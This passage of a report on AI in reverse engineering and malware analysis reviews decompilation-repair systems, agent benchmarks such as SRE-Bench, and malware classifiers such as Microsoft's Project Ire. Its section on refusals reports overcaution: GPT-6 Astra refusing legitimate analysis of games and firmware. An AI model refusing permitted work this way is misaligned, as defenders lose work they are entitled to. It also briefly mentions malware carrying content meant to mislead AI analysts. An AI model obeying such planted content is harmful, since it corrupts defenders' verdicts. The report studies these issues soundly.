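A malware analyst could be misled in the same way. Some of LLM4Decompile's rewrites changed a constant, and constants often make code distinctive enough for a signature. A rule based on an invented constant would match nothing. The analyst can avoid this by checking the constant against the assembly, but that uses up some of the time the readable version saved.

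### Checking the code against the original

Running the recovered code beside the original exposes most of these mistakes, and several systems now do this automatically. PCodeTrans, built by Cui and colleagues, repairs one function at a time. It gathers the definitions the function needs and has a language model fix any compiler errors. It then replaces the original function with the repaired one in the running program and runs the program's own tests. If a test fails, the system looks for memory errors, then compares the two versions step by step to find where their values or branches first differ. The model receives this evidence and tries again, up to three times.

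The researchers tried this on 120 programs from two standard collections of Linux utilities, Coreutils and Binutils. More than 99.5% of the functions passed, compared with 66% and 79% for Hex-Rays' output without repairs. On stripped binaries, the rates were 96.8% for Coreutils and 98.4% for Binutils. A stripped Coreutils program has 125 functions on average, so a failure rate of 3.2% leaves about four faulty functions in each. Only 26% of the stripped Coreutils programs had no faulty functions. Code that the tests never run also goes unchecked.

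*Revisiting Re-executability* (Hu, Wang and Leach, 2026) presents SymDec, a system that goes beyond existing tests by using symbolic execution, which treats a function's inputs as unknowns and works out what conditions lead down each path through the code. A solver then searches for an input on which the original and the recovered version give different results. SymDec runs both on that input to confirm the difference, then passes the result to a language model to guide the next repair.

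SymDec's final versions of the source code passed ten fixed tests in 97.2% of 960 cases, which covered 120 functions, each compiled in eight ways. In 56.5% of cases, the code also completed the deeper comparison with no differences found. Most of the other cases ran out of time or finished only part of the comparison, so their code may still be correct.

Symbolic comparison found real differences in 4.5% of the first versions to pass all ten tests. Liu, Raff and Micinski's fuzzer had found differences in 4.9% of test-passing code. The studies used different functions and models, but both suggest that roughly one in twenty functions that pass the usual tests is wrong. The true share could be higher, since neither method tries every input.

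### The rebuilt video games

By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games, work that used to take teams of volunteers years. On 15 October decomp.dev, a website for such projects, announced that it was closing. The site said that AI had broken the community side of the work, according to *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (404 Media, 2026). TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the task suits AI agents because they can check the result automatically against the original game.

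Many game projects compile the recovered source code with the game's original compiler and settings, and accept a function only if it reproduces the original machine code exactly. An agent can make a change, compile it, count the remaining differences and try again thousands of times without asking a person. An exact match also rules out errors like the one in decode6, because identical instructions behave identically even on inputs that nobody tested. It doesn't show that the names are right, because names don't affect the instructions.

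The games aren't a controlled experiment. Models also improved during 2026, and the news reports don't separate that improvement from the effect of automatic checking. PCodeTrans provides more direct evidence. Of the 320 Coreutils functions that compiled but failed their tests, GPT-5.1 repaired 245 once it had information from running the program.

### How far checking carries over to malware

A malware analyst also has the original binary, so could in principle run the same checks. Checking for an exact match requires neither a test suite nor running the malware, but the analyst would have to work out the right compiler, version and settings from the file. If the attacker used a tool that scrambles the instructions after compilation, ordinary source code may never reproduce them. If the program is packed, the analyst would first have to extract the hidden code.

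Checks that run the code can require information that the binary doesn't contain. PCodeTrans relies on test suites written by the programs' developers, and malware doesn't come with one. Hu and colleagues partly solved this problem by generating test inputs automatically for half of their functions and running the original binary to find the correct outputs. However, they also gave SymDec each function's argument types, which a stripped binary doesn't record.

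Much of what malware does involves the operating system or the attacker's server, both of which are hard to reproduce in a test of one function. If code runs only after a particular command from the server, a sandbox run without that command won't test it.

Obfuscation is the largest unknown. The tests described here used mostly ordinary open-source programs and short exercises, and none measured success on obfuscated malware. Tan, Tian and colleagues reassure readers that obfuscation makes effective decompilation of commercial software impossible. That is probably too strong as a generalization, but malware authors can obfuscate their code too.

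Defenders don't always need a perfect reconstruction, because an analyst may need to understand only a few distinctive functions to write a signature. Gao and colleagues recommend the more readable language-model output for malware work, where quick understanding matters. A sensible compromise is to read the model's version first and save the slower checks for the functions that the detection will depend on.

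Defenders also don't need to decompile every variant. SymDec spends up to a minute exploring each of the two versions of a function, so comparing all the functions in a 125-function program once, one after another, would take about four hours. That is far too slow to check 515,000 new files a day. However, the VirusTotal data suggested that these files belong to fewer than a hundred families a day, and checking one program from each would take roughly 400 hours, or a day's work for about 17 machines. This estimate leaves out repeated repairs and the cost of the language model, and it assumes that malware is no larger or harder to analyse than a Linux utility.

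## Can AI agents reverse engineer an unfamiliar program on their own?

An analyst who has decompiled a program's individual functions still has to decide which ones matter, what the program does as a whole, and when to stop reading the code and run it. AI agents can now make those decisions too. In the most demanding public test, the strongest agent fully reverse engineered most of the private programs it was graded on, while the other models on general release did so for fewer than a third.

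### The agent loop

A control program gives the language model a binary, a task and a list of tools. The model replies with a command, and the control program runs it on an isolated machine and returns the output. The model then chooses the next command, and so on until it submits an answer or runs out of time or money. The tools usually include a decompiler and a debugger, which pauses a running program so that the user can inspect its memory. Some tasks also need an emulator, which imitates a different kind of computer.

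Suppose a puzzle program asks for a password, and its file contains the text "NBQMF". An agent might try that text first, but the program rejects it. The agent then decompiles the function that checks the password and finds a loop that moves each letter the user types forward by one before comparing the result with the stored text. It hypothesizes that the stored text is the password after this change. It writes a short script to move the letters back, gets "MAPLE", and runs the program again to test that password.

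*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) divided reverse engineering into eight stages, from identifying the file type to producing the final answer, and recorded which stages agents reached. It tested nine models from the Claude and GPT-5 families on 88 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must recover a secret string from a program. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 62% of them.

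On the harder of the two puzzle collections, agents were equally likely to work out how the program's branches fitted together in successful and failed runs. But they recognised the program's central algorithm in 76% of successful runs and 46% of failed ones. Successful agents also tended to move from reading the code to writing a script based on it, as in the password example, while failed agents kept rereading the same code.

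More resources helped only a little. Raising the spending limit from $3 to $5 per puzzle let Opus 4.7 solve 14% of the puzzles it had failed, and the other changes turned between 10% and 15% of failures into successes. Each agent had only one attempt per puzzle, so some of these successes may have been luck.

### Small puzzles and full-size programs

Agents do well on very small programs. *CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested them on twelve puzzles generated for the benchmark, each 17 to 54 lines long, with five minutes per puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved eleven, Claude Opus 4.7 seven and the Chinese model Kimi K2 five. On eight more complicated puzzles from the internet, the same models solved three, two and one. Some agents found the code that checked the answer but went on exploring until their time ran out.

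GPT-5.5 did far worse on SRE-Bench, which Spence and colleagues designed to resemble real reverse engineering. It fully solved only 10 of 262 binaries, even with up to six hours for each.

Experts spent more than 5,000 hours building SRE-Bench. They wrote 19 programs from scratch in C, C++, Rust and Go, averaging 16,900 lines. Sixteen of the programs come in 16 binaries each, eight of them ordinary builds with different compiler settings and eight with added protection against analysis. The other three are firmware, the built-in software of a device, and come in two versions each. Every binary has six tasks. An automatic grader marks them and gives the agent no feedback during the run.

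The team keeps the programs private and runs the tests for other researchers itself. A model that recognises a program from its training data can skip much of the analysis, because even a rough idea of the program's purpose helps it decide what to look for. Spence and colleagues measured this effect by setting the same compression task with three different programs, each compiled in eight ways without added protection.

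| Program | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved by GPT-5.5 | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small private program of about 1,100 lines | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | $0.90–1.60 | 5–7 minutes |
| Public program with about 200 lines changed | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | $2.19–2.78 | 10–11 minutes |
| Full-size private program from SRE-Bench | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | $24–31 | 95–97 minutes |

The small program wasn't hard to reverse engineer just because it was private, and the public program was easy even though it was real, deployed software. The two models differed only on the program that was both private and large. The comparison covers a single kind of program, so the exact figures may not apply to others. But it suggests that malware adapted from a public project, like some of the APT36 group's tools, could be much easier to analyse than malware written from scratch.

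### Results with ordinary access

Progress was fast. When Spence and colleagues published the first version of their paper on 11 August 2026, the best of five models fully solved 31.5% of the binaries, according to *SRE-Bench*, DAPLab's project page at Columbia University. A revised version added OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which solved 82.3%.

These figures come from a setup similar to what a customer would get. The models' safeguards were on, every agent had the same tools, and each run stopped after 500 steps or six hours. The percentages cover only binaries for which a run produced gradable output.

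| Model | Binaries graded | Fully solved | Mean score out of 6 | Cost per binary | Time per binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 82.3% | 5.55 | $13.50 | 18 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 31.5% | 3.69 | $42.50 | 88 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 26.9% | 2.58 | $34.70 | 123 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 12.5% | 1.91 | $23.60 | 81 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 3.8% | 1.02 | $17.80 | 46 minutes |
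| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 262 | 0.8% | 0.85 | $0.50 | 61 minutes |
| Grok 4.5 | 218 | 0.9% | 0.45 | $13.50 | 66 minutes |
| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 0% | 0.21 | $26.60 | 149 minutes |

Astra's lead is real but somewhat exaggerated. It has the fewest graded binaries, mainly because it often refused the work on safety grounds. Its ungraded binaries include all six firmware binaries and all 64 games, which were hard enough that Sol didn't fully solve any. On the other 192 binaries, Astra solved 149 (78%), even counting every ungraded run as a failure. Sol solved about 75 (39%), based on the percentages in Vals AI's public leaderboard, *SRE Bench* (2026).

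Astra was also cheaper and faster than Sol, making 61 calls to the model per binary compared with Sol's 196. Nearly every agent used a disassembler and a decompiler, whatever its score, so Vals AI concludes that access to tools doesn't explain the differences in score between models. Spending more on a binary didn't raise scores either. The most expensive runs were mostly on protected programs that the agent never worked out.

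### Results without limits

Spence and colleagues also report tests with the safeguards off and no spending limit, a setup customers can't use. The agents ran in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own agent software, and each had four attempts at every binary.

| Model at its highest effort setting | Solved on a single attempt | Solved at least once in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |
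| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 56.8% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 68.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 53.9% | 61.8% |

These figures cover all 262 binaries, including the games, so they better measure what the models can do. Some of the paper's authors work at OpenAI and Anthropic, but the automatic grading leaves little room for favouritism.

More reasoning greatly improved the results. Sol solved 5.8% of the binaries on a single attempt at its medium setting and 55.8% at its highest, where it wrote about eight times as much text. Astra solved 52.3% at its lowest setting and 88.0% at its highest. Benkraouda and colleagues had found that extra effort sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and they concluded that agents lacked competence, not resources. The SRE-Bench results show that this conclusion doesn't hold for newer models on long programs, though it may have been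 true of the older models and short puzzles in their study.

Some evidence also comes from real software. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra found a flaw in an up-to-date mobile device by reverse engineering part of the device's system software.

### Choosing the right attempt

Astra's 99.2% is the share of binaries for which at least one of four attempts was fully correct. All four were correct for 191 binaries and none for two. For the other 69, Astra produced both correct and incorrect answers, which could be told apart only with the private grader, and an analyst studying new malware wouldn't have one. Across all the binaries, picking one of the four attempts at random would give the right answer 88% of the time, no better than running the agent once.

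The value of repeated attempts therefore depends on whether the agent or a person can recognise a correct answer. This is easy in the file-format tasks, for example, where the agent has a program that compresses files and must write one that restores them. The agent can test its program by compressing its own files and checking that they are restored intact. Astra failed only one of its 256 attempts at these tasks.

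In the games, the agent must find six hidden behaviours that give no visible sign when the player triggers them. Astra failed 81 of 256 attempts at these games, almost two-thirds of its failures. The games may simply have been harder, but the difference fits the evidence from decompilation, where models did much better once they could check their output against the original program.

An analyst can check an agent's description of malware against a sandbox run, but only for behaviour that appears during the run. Spence and colleagues suggest making the agent choose one of its four answers before the grader sees them, but they haven't tested this.

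### Protection, names and programming languages

SRE-Bench also covers obfuscation, which the decompilation studies largely left out. It has 128 binaries with added protection. More than half of the protective techniques have no public implementation, so a model is unlikely to have learned to undo them from examples.

Spence and colleagues compared builds that differed only in whether they were protected. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.69 points without protection and 2.50 with it. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 5.33, the second-highest score without protection, to 0.32, and the weaker models scored 0.33 or less. Protection lowered GPT-6 Astra's score by only 0.10 points but raised its cost per point from $2.15 to $3.18. Sol's cost per point rose from $6.52 to $22.39.

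Part of Sol's difficulty was probably the limit on each run. Without that limit, it fully solved 44% to 50% of the protected binaries on a single attempt, depending on the type of protection, compared with 64% of the unprotected ones. The researchers describe their protection software as an early version meant to make analysis harder, not to prevent it. Malware authors could use stronger protection, so Astra's result doesn't show that protection has stopped working.

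Removing function and variable names lowered the scores of the four weakest models by 50–71%, but lowered those of Sol, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 by only 10–15% and did not lower Astra's. The researchers infer that weaker models depend on names to understand a program. Weaker models can't easily restore the names themselves. In *REBENCH*, Won, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked seven small open models to guess missing names and types from decompiled or assembly code, without any tools. For variable names in optimised code for ordinary PC processors, the models scored only about 0.05 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. These models date from 2023 to 2025 and are far smaller than the ones that lead SRE-Bench.

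Most models scored higher on programs written in C than on those written in Rust or Go. Spence and colleagues attribute this partly to decompilers, which produce C-like code, and partly to the models' training data. Rust and Go also add a lot of supporting code to every binary.

| Model | C | C++ | Rust | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.22 | 5.44 | 5.62 | 5.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.24 | 3.64 | 3.43 | 3.39 |
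| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.68 | 2.73 | 2.39 | 2.54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.32 | 1.88 | 1.52 | 1.91 |

Astra appears to reverse the pattern in large part because the games are missing. In the tests without limits, it solved 91% of the C games on a single attempt but only 36% of the Rust ones. With the games included, its average was about 90% for C, 89% for C++ and Go, and 82% for Rust. SRE-Bench doesn't include the rarer languages that the APT36 group used.

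### The malware tasks

The type of program affected scores more than the language did, and malware was the worst category for most models.

| Type of program | What the agent must do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network protocol | Write a client that can communicate with the server | 4.84 | 4.88 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
| File format | Write a decoder for compressed files | 6.00 | 4.16 | 3.08 | 1.61 |
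| Game | Trigger hidden behaviours | None graded | 3.57 | 2.69 | 2.28 |
| Malware | Write a tool that cleans an infected machine | 5.72 | 2.06 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Firmware | Take control of a simulated device | None graded | 6.00 | 1.67 | 4.67 |

The benchmark's malware is harmless, runs on Linux and imitates six kinds of malicious behaviour inside a sandbox. The agent must write a clean-up tool, and earns a point for each behaviour only if the tool removes every trace of it, leaves harmless data alone and stops the behaviour from returning. A tool that changes anything that was on the machine before the infection scores zero overall.

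An agent can therefore understand most of the program and still get no points. Some agents may also have misread the instructions. When the researchers added one sentence explaining how they graded the clean-up, Opus 5.5's success rate across the whole benchmark rose from 76.3% to 82.1%, though Mythos 5.1's barely changed.

The low scores probably underestimate how useful the weaker models would be for writing signatures, which doesn't require fully understanding the program. But strict grading doesn't explain the whole gap, because the same rules applied to Astra, which averaged 5.72. In the tests without limits, Astra solved 88% of the malware binaries on a single attempt, Opus 5.5 solved 84%, Sol 20%, and Mythos 5.1 8%.

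### People working with a language model

Most analysts who use language models use them as assistants, and a model can help an analyst even if it couldn't finish the job alone. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this assistance helps 24 novices and 24 experts. Each person analysed two programs of just over 400 lines without running them, one with a language model built into the decompiler and one without. The participants then explained in writing how each program worked, and two researchers scored the explanations out of eight.

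The main measure was points of understanding per minute. Novices averaged 0.04 without the model and 0.07 with it, a gain of about 98% before rounding, which brought them level with the experts. The experts gained little, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. (Another passage in the paper gives the novices' unaided average as 0.06, which would make their gain closer to a sixth.)

In the experts' overall result, gains and losses roughly cancelled out. With the model, they worked up to 2.4 times faster on functions that implement well-known algorithms, such as standard ways of encoding or compressing data. But they took at least three times as long on two functions with custom logic. Known algorithms are common in training data, so a model can often identify them quickly. The custom parts of a program are harder, and they are often what an analyst most needs to understand.

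The model misled people most when they asked it to find security flaws. Three participants reported a memory error that didn't exist because the model had suggested it, and they spent more than twice the average time on the functions involved. People who used the flaw-finding feature more also tended to understand the programs less well. Yet the model didn't increase the number of mistaken explanations overall, as half of the 20 came from people working without it.

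Experts using the model ended up with an average of 84 recovered names, types and comments, compared with 54 without it. Only those that people added themselves, not those the model added, had a measurable link with better understanding. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name forces an analyst to decide what a function does. But people who already understood the program may have found it easier to name things, so the link doesn't prove that naming helped.

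The participants used models such as GPT-4o, which are far weaker than those that now lead SRE-Bench, and the programs were not obfuscated. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes and might help experts more. But an analyst with four conflicting answers from Astra would face the same problem as those three participants, and it would be harder because the wrong answers would come from a model that is usually right. Neither study measured how often people would choose the right answer.

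## Can AI agents decide reliably whether a file is malicious?

An analyst can know exactly what a program does and still be unsure whether it is malware. Suppose a program starts whenever the computer does, connects to a server and runs the commands that the server sends. An IT department might install it to fix employees' computers remotely, and an intruder might install the same program to control them. The difference is who installed it and whether the computer's owner agreed, and the file may contain no evidence of either. Analysts and AI agents both have to infer the program's purpose from indirect evidence.

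In the harder of Microsoft's two published tests of an AI agent that classifies files, about nine in ten of the files it flagged as malicious were malware. But it missed about three-quarters of the malware, so its verdict that a file was harmless was very weak evidence that the file was safe.

### No automatic check

Language models became much better at decompiling once they could run the recovered code beside the original, but no similar check exists for a verdict on whether a file is malicious. Microsoft explains in *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* that malware classification lacks a "computable validator", meaning a program that could confirm the answer. Many software features, such as protection against reverse engineering, also don't clearly show whether a program is malicious.

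Researchers score agents against labels that depend largely on human judgement, which can be wrong. According to Help Net Security's *Project Ire*, Microsoft research manager Mike Walker said that in several cases the company's agent had contradicted a human expert and been right.

### How Project Ire reaches a verdict

Microsoft announced Project Ire, a prototype agent, on 5 August 2025. It receives a file with no information about where the file came from or why anyone suspects it.

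In the first step, triage, automated tools identify the file's type, its structure and the parts to examine more closely. The system then uses Ghidra and angr, another analysis framework, to reconstruct the program's control flow graph, the map of blocks and jumps that a decompiler also builds. The agent organises its findings around this graph and uses it to guide the rest of the analysis.

Next, the language model examines the program function by function. It can call several decompilers, search documentation, or use a sandbox that analyses the program's memory. It summarises the important functions and adds each result to a "chain of evidence", a log that a human reviewer can read.

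The agent can call a validator tool, which checks the claims in the agent's report against the chain of evidence, using statements from malware experts on Microsoft's team. The agent then writes a final report and classifies the file as malicious or benign.

One of the published reports covers a program that disables antivirus software. Ire found a function that searches the running programs for certain names and shuts down those that match, and another that supplies the names of security products. It also mistook a third function for a defence against debugging. The validator marked that claim as unsupported, and Microsoft later fixed the cause by updating its decompiler rules. The overall verdict was still correct.

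This kind of validator can reject unsupported claims, but it can't add behaviour that the agent never noticed, so it should prevent false alarms more than missed malware. Ire's results fit that pattern, although Microsoft gives no figures for the agent without its validator.

### Few false alarms, many misses

Microsoft's first test used Windows drivers, the programs that let the operating system control hardware. The malicious ones came from a public database of drivers that attackers have used to get around security controls, and the harmless ones came from Windows Update. The second test used nearly 4,000 files awaiting expert review that none of Microsoft's other automated tools could classify.

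| Test | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows drivers | 0.98 | 0.83 | 2% |
| Files awaiting expert review | 0.89 | 0.26 | 4% |

The files in the second test were newer than the training data of Ire's language models, so the models couldn't have memorised them. Microsoft doesn't say whether this was also true of the drivers. The gap in recall may therefore come partly from the models recognising well-known drivers and partly from the second set being harder.

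Microsoft doesn't give the number of malicious files in the second test, but the three rates together imply that there were roughly 2,200 among the 4,000. On that estimate, Ire flagged about 650 files, of which 580 were malicious and 70 harmless. About 1,640 of the roughly 3,350 files it didn't flag were also malicious.

A "malicious" verdict from Ire raised the probability that a file was malware from about 55% to 89%, but a "benign" verdict lowered it only to about 49%. An analyst who cleared every file Ire labeled benign would have been wrong about nearly half of them.

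The agent's best use in such a queue is to put likely malware at the front. If Microsoft blocked every flagged file without further review, the queue would shrink by about a sixth, and experts would still have to examine the rest. Microsoft would also block around 70 harmless programs. That could do a lot of harm if one of them were widely used, since Microsoft's Defender products protect more than a billion devices a month.

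Low recall is less damaging here than it would be in a product's only detector. Microsoft's other tools had already examined every file in the test without reaching a decision, so each correct detection was a gain. The large share of malicious files in the test kept precision high. If only 1% of the files had been malicious, as in the earlier base-rate example, about 6% of the alarms would have been correct at the same error rates.

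Microsoft also reports that Ire was the first reverse engineer at the company, human or machine, to build a case strong enough to justify automatically blocking a specific malware sample from an advanced hacking group. This single example shows that the agent's evidence can meet the standard for blocking, but not how often it does.

### One more case in June 2026

In June 2026, Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* described how the agent analyzed a variant that most scanners had missed. LOTUSLITE is a backdoor, a program that gives an attacker continuing access to a computer. The security company Acronis had already published an analysis of LOTUSLITE. Microsoft's researchers searched VirusTotal for files that behaved the same way and found one whose hash was not on Acronis's list.

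On 28 May, one of VirusTotal's 72 scanners flagged the file. A week later, 7 of 70 did, including Microsoft's. Ire classified the file as malicious in a single run using only its decompiler-based tools. Its report described how the program installs itself, communicates with its server and survives a restart. The file names, folders and a constant in the network messages differed from those in Acronis's sample, but the behaviour was much the same. Ire did not identify the malware family; Microsoft's researchers did so by comparing Ire's report with Acronis's.

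Signatures written for related malware miss this kind of variant. But the researchers had chosen the file because it resembled known malware, so a system that called every file malicious would also have classified it correctly. A fairer test would have included harmless programs with similar functions, such as remote-support tools.

The case also shows how names can mislead a model. One function's name suggested that it dealt with a network driver, but it only made the program start at login. Ire noted the suspicious name but did not claim that the program intercepted network traffic. Microsoft warns that a less careful agent might have made that claim, and that defenders might then have written rules for behaviour that didn't exist.

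The June report contains no new accuracy figures, and neither does the project page, *Project Ire* (2025), which Microsoft updated that month. The results in the table therefore predate the models that now lead SRE-Bench, and a current version of Ire might do considerably better.

### Judging decompiled code in one step

In *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models*, Chawla and Prasad (2026) decompiled Windows programs with Ghidra and asked language models to answer true or false on whether each program was malicious, without having the models investigate further.

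Without special training, most of the models raised too many false alarms to be useful. On files from 2017, Llama 3.3 flagged 79% of the harmless programs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 47%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, flagging 14% of the harmless programs and catching 74% of the malware. Chawla and Prasad then trained Gemini further on 200 of the 2017 files and tested it on 148 newer ones. They compared it with XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method trained on features of the 2017 files. The percentages below are calculated from their counts of right and wrong verdicts.

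| Classifier | Malware caught (of 120) | Harmless files flagged (of 28) | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71 (59%) | 4 (14%) | 95% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, further trained | 101 (84%) | 6 (21%) | 94% | 83% |
| XGBoost | 106 (88%) | 4 (14%) | 96% | 88% |

Chawla and Prasad conclude that the trained language model beat XGBoost, whose accuracy they put at about 74%. But by their own counts, XGBoost caught more malware, raised fewer false alarms and reached 88% accuracy. Unless those counts are wrong, the study provides no evidence that the language model was better.

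The 94% precision also depends on four in five of the test files being malware. With equal numbers of malicious and harmless files, the same error rates would give a precision of about 80%. The researchers chose system drivers and low-level utilities as the harmless files because these work closely with the operating system, as malware often does. There were only 28 harmless files, so the actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 40%.

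File size was another obstacle. One 187-kilobyte program decompiled into about 2.5 megabytes of text, more than some models could read at once. The researchers had to leave out many large files, so the results provide little evidence about the larger programs that analysts also have to judge.

### Judging a summary of the file

A model can process far more files if it is given a short summary of each one. *MARS* (Choi, 2026) gave six models the headers, imported functions, text strings and signature details of 1,195 Windows and Linux programs, about half of them malicious. The main test did not include decompiled code. In the table, a verdict of "suspicious" or "malicious" counts as an alarm.

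| Model | Windows malware caught | Harmless Windows files flagged | Linux malware caught | Harmless Linux files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.3% | 18.5% | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.7% | 0.3% | 89.6% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.3% | 10.4% | 59.4% | 0.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 91.7% | 1.0% | 92.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.0% | 2.4% | 73.2% | 0% |
| Gemma4-31B | 76.7% | 1.7% | 85.9% | 0.7% |

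Choi estimates that these verdicts cost between $3 and $6 per thousand files, which is thousands of times less per file than a full SRE-Bench analysis. The best results also look much better than Ire's, but Choi's files were far easier to tell apart. In Choi's collection, 88% of the 32-bit Windows programs were malicious, compared with 14% of the 64-bit ones. A simple classifier that used only each file's processor type, size, randomness, packing and signature status scored 93.6% on Windows, where the score is the average of the share of malware caught and the share of harmless files cleared. The language models averaged 92.4%. On Linux, the language models averaged 90.9% and the classifier scored 88.8%.

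The simple classifier was trained on files from the same collection, an advantage the language models did not have. On the 300 files where it was least certain, it was right 71% of the time, while the language models were right 84% to 94% of the time. The language models were evidently using other information, though not necessarily about the files' behaviour. They could have recognised a product name or publisher in the text strings, which would not help with unfamiliar software.

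Even if an agent raises no false alarms on 300 harmless files, its actual false positive rate could still be about 1%, high enough for most alarms on ordinary computers to be false. Choi also acknowledges that the collection doesn't adequately cover administrative tools and potentially unwanted programs, where intent is hardest to judge.

The same model can also give different answers when it analyzes the same file again. Choi ran three of the models ten times each on a smaller set that included 30 Windows files. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the same decision about whether to raise an alarm in all ten runs for only 21 of the 30 Windows files, compared with 26 for DeepSeek and 27 for GLM.

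### Making a verdict easier to check

Choi also tested a way of separating the evidence from the decision. The model lists a program's suspicious features and gives each one a type and a severity. A fixed formula then multiplies a weight for the type by a factor for the severity and adds up the results:

score = sum of (type weight × severity factor)

For example, a sign that the program may start itself automatically has a weight of 2.0, and a network address has a weight of 1.0. If the first has severity 4 (a factor of 1.25) and the second has severity 3 (a factor of 1), the score is 2.5 + 1.0 = 3.5. With the threshold Choi set for GLM-5.2, scores from 3.025 up to 6.05 count as suspicious. The harmless remote-support program described at the start of this section could easily have both features.

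All six models were 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points more accurate when they gave the verdict directly than when a formula produced it. The formula may lose information about how features fit together, but the two methods also used different prompts, so the study can't isolate the cause.

Anyone can see exactly how the formula produced a verdict. Choi correctly recalculated all 9,456 stored verdicts, including those from two models that their provider had withdrawn, without calling a model again. A model's written explanation may be convincing without giving the reason that determined its answer. Similarly, Ire's chain of evidence lets a reviewer check each claim about the program, but it can't prove that those claims led to the verdict.

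### CrowdStrike's claims for its agent

Security companies already sell agents that give verdicts on files. CrowdStrike says its Malware Analysis Agent examines a file's structure, runs it in a sandbox, checks it against more than 5,000 YARA rules and searches over 8.5 billion samples for similar files. The agent then assigns a threat level and, where possible, a malware family. The company claims this reduces hours of work to minutes.

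These are CrowdStrike's claims about its own product, and it gives no precision, recall or false positive rate for the agent's verdicts. It does cite perfect detection and no false positives in a 2025 evaluation by MITRE, a US research organisation. But that evaluation tested CrowdStrike's wider security platform, which uses some of the same technology, against a limited set of staged attacks, so it provides little evidence of how the agent would judge thousands of unfamiliar files.

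Ire works without context, whereas CrowdStrike's agent can compare a new file with a huge library of old ones. That should help most with variants of known malware and least with programs unlike any in the library. A wrong verdict from CrowdStrike's agent could also do more harm, because the system can isolate computers and block network addresses after the agent has finished.

### When the model refuses

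Some malware carries content meant to mislead AI analysts, so an agent has to treat everything inside a file as untrusted. The model may also refuse to examine the file. AI companies train models to refuse harmful requests and also run classifiers to block them, but these safeguards can stop legitimate security work too.

In SRE-Bench's public setting, only 181 of GPT-6 Astra's 262 runs produced a gradable result, mainly because of refusals. The tasks did not focus on exploiting security flaws, and Spence and colleagues question how practical the model is for reverse engineering. If every ungraded run is counted as a failure, Astra solved 57% of the binaries, compared with 88% in the tests without safeguards or a spending limit.

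The refusals were unexpectedly concentrated on games and firmware, which accounted for 70 of the 81 ungraded runs, so at most 11 could have been on the 64 malware binaries. The safeguards apparently interfered more with analyzing a dungeon game than with cleaning up after imitation malware, which makes it hard for a defender to predict which files an agent will refuse.

Switching to a model that doesn't refuse can mean using a much weaker one. The three models with gradable results for every binary each fully solved less than 4% of them. The loss in performance is smaller for quick verdicts based on a summary. GLM-5.2, one of the three, was among the better models in Choi's test of that task.

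### Vetted access for defenders

AI companies have responded by relaxing safeguards for people whose identity and work they have checked. OpenAI introduced its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, the company later extended it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI also released a model for them that refuses less often and can analyse compiled software for signs of malware.

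OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the two levels above ordinary access that the programme offered by May. Approved defenders could use GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals for malware analysis, binary reverse engineering and writing detections. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for work such as authorised penetration testing. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The safeguards still blocked activities such as stealing passwords and deploying malware.

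Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels since October 2026. The lowest, Defense Access, covers analysing malware and writing detections, and is open to individuals and organisations on paid plans. Applicants must prove their identity and describe their work, and Anthropic aims to reply within two days. The higher levels are for organisations that test systems by attacking them. Users without approval can still ask Anthropic's general models to sort security alerts, but Anthropic warned in an October version of the same page that the safety classifiers may interrupt malware analysis.

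Approval has conditions that matter for large-scale defence. Anthropic normally retains participants' data to watch for misuse, which could be awkward for an investigator handling a victim's confidential files. It may also reject an organisation because of its legal environment, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers.

Basic approval covers only an organisation's own security work. A security company that wants to use the models on its customers' behalf needs separate permission for each service or product. In October, Anthropic was accepting these applications only for services in which the security company's staff run the model and review the results. By early December, it was also accepting them for defensive products whose customers can't instruct the model or see its raw output. Products that let customers prompt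 the model directly were still not eligible.

Anthropic says that even approved users should expect some refusals, and neither company's description of its programme gives a refusal rate. An automated system must therefore be able to send each refused file to another model or a human analyst.

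## Can software recognise a known program after its code has changed?

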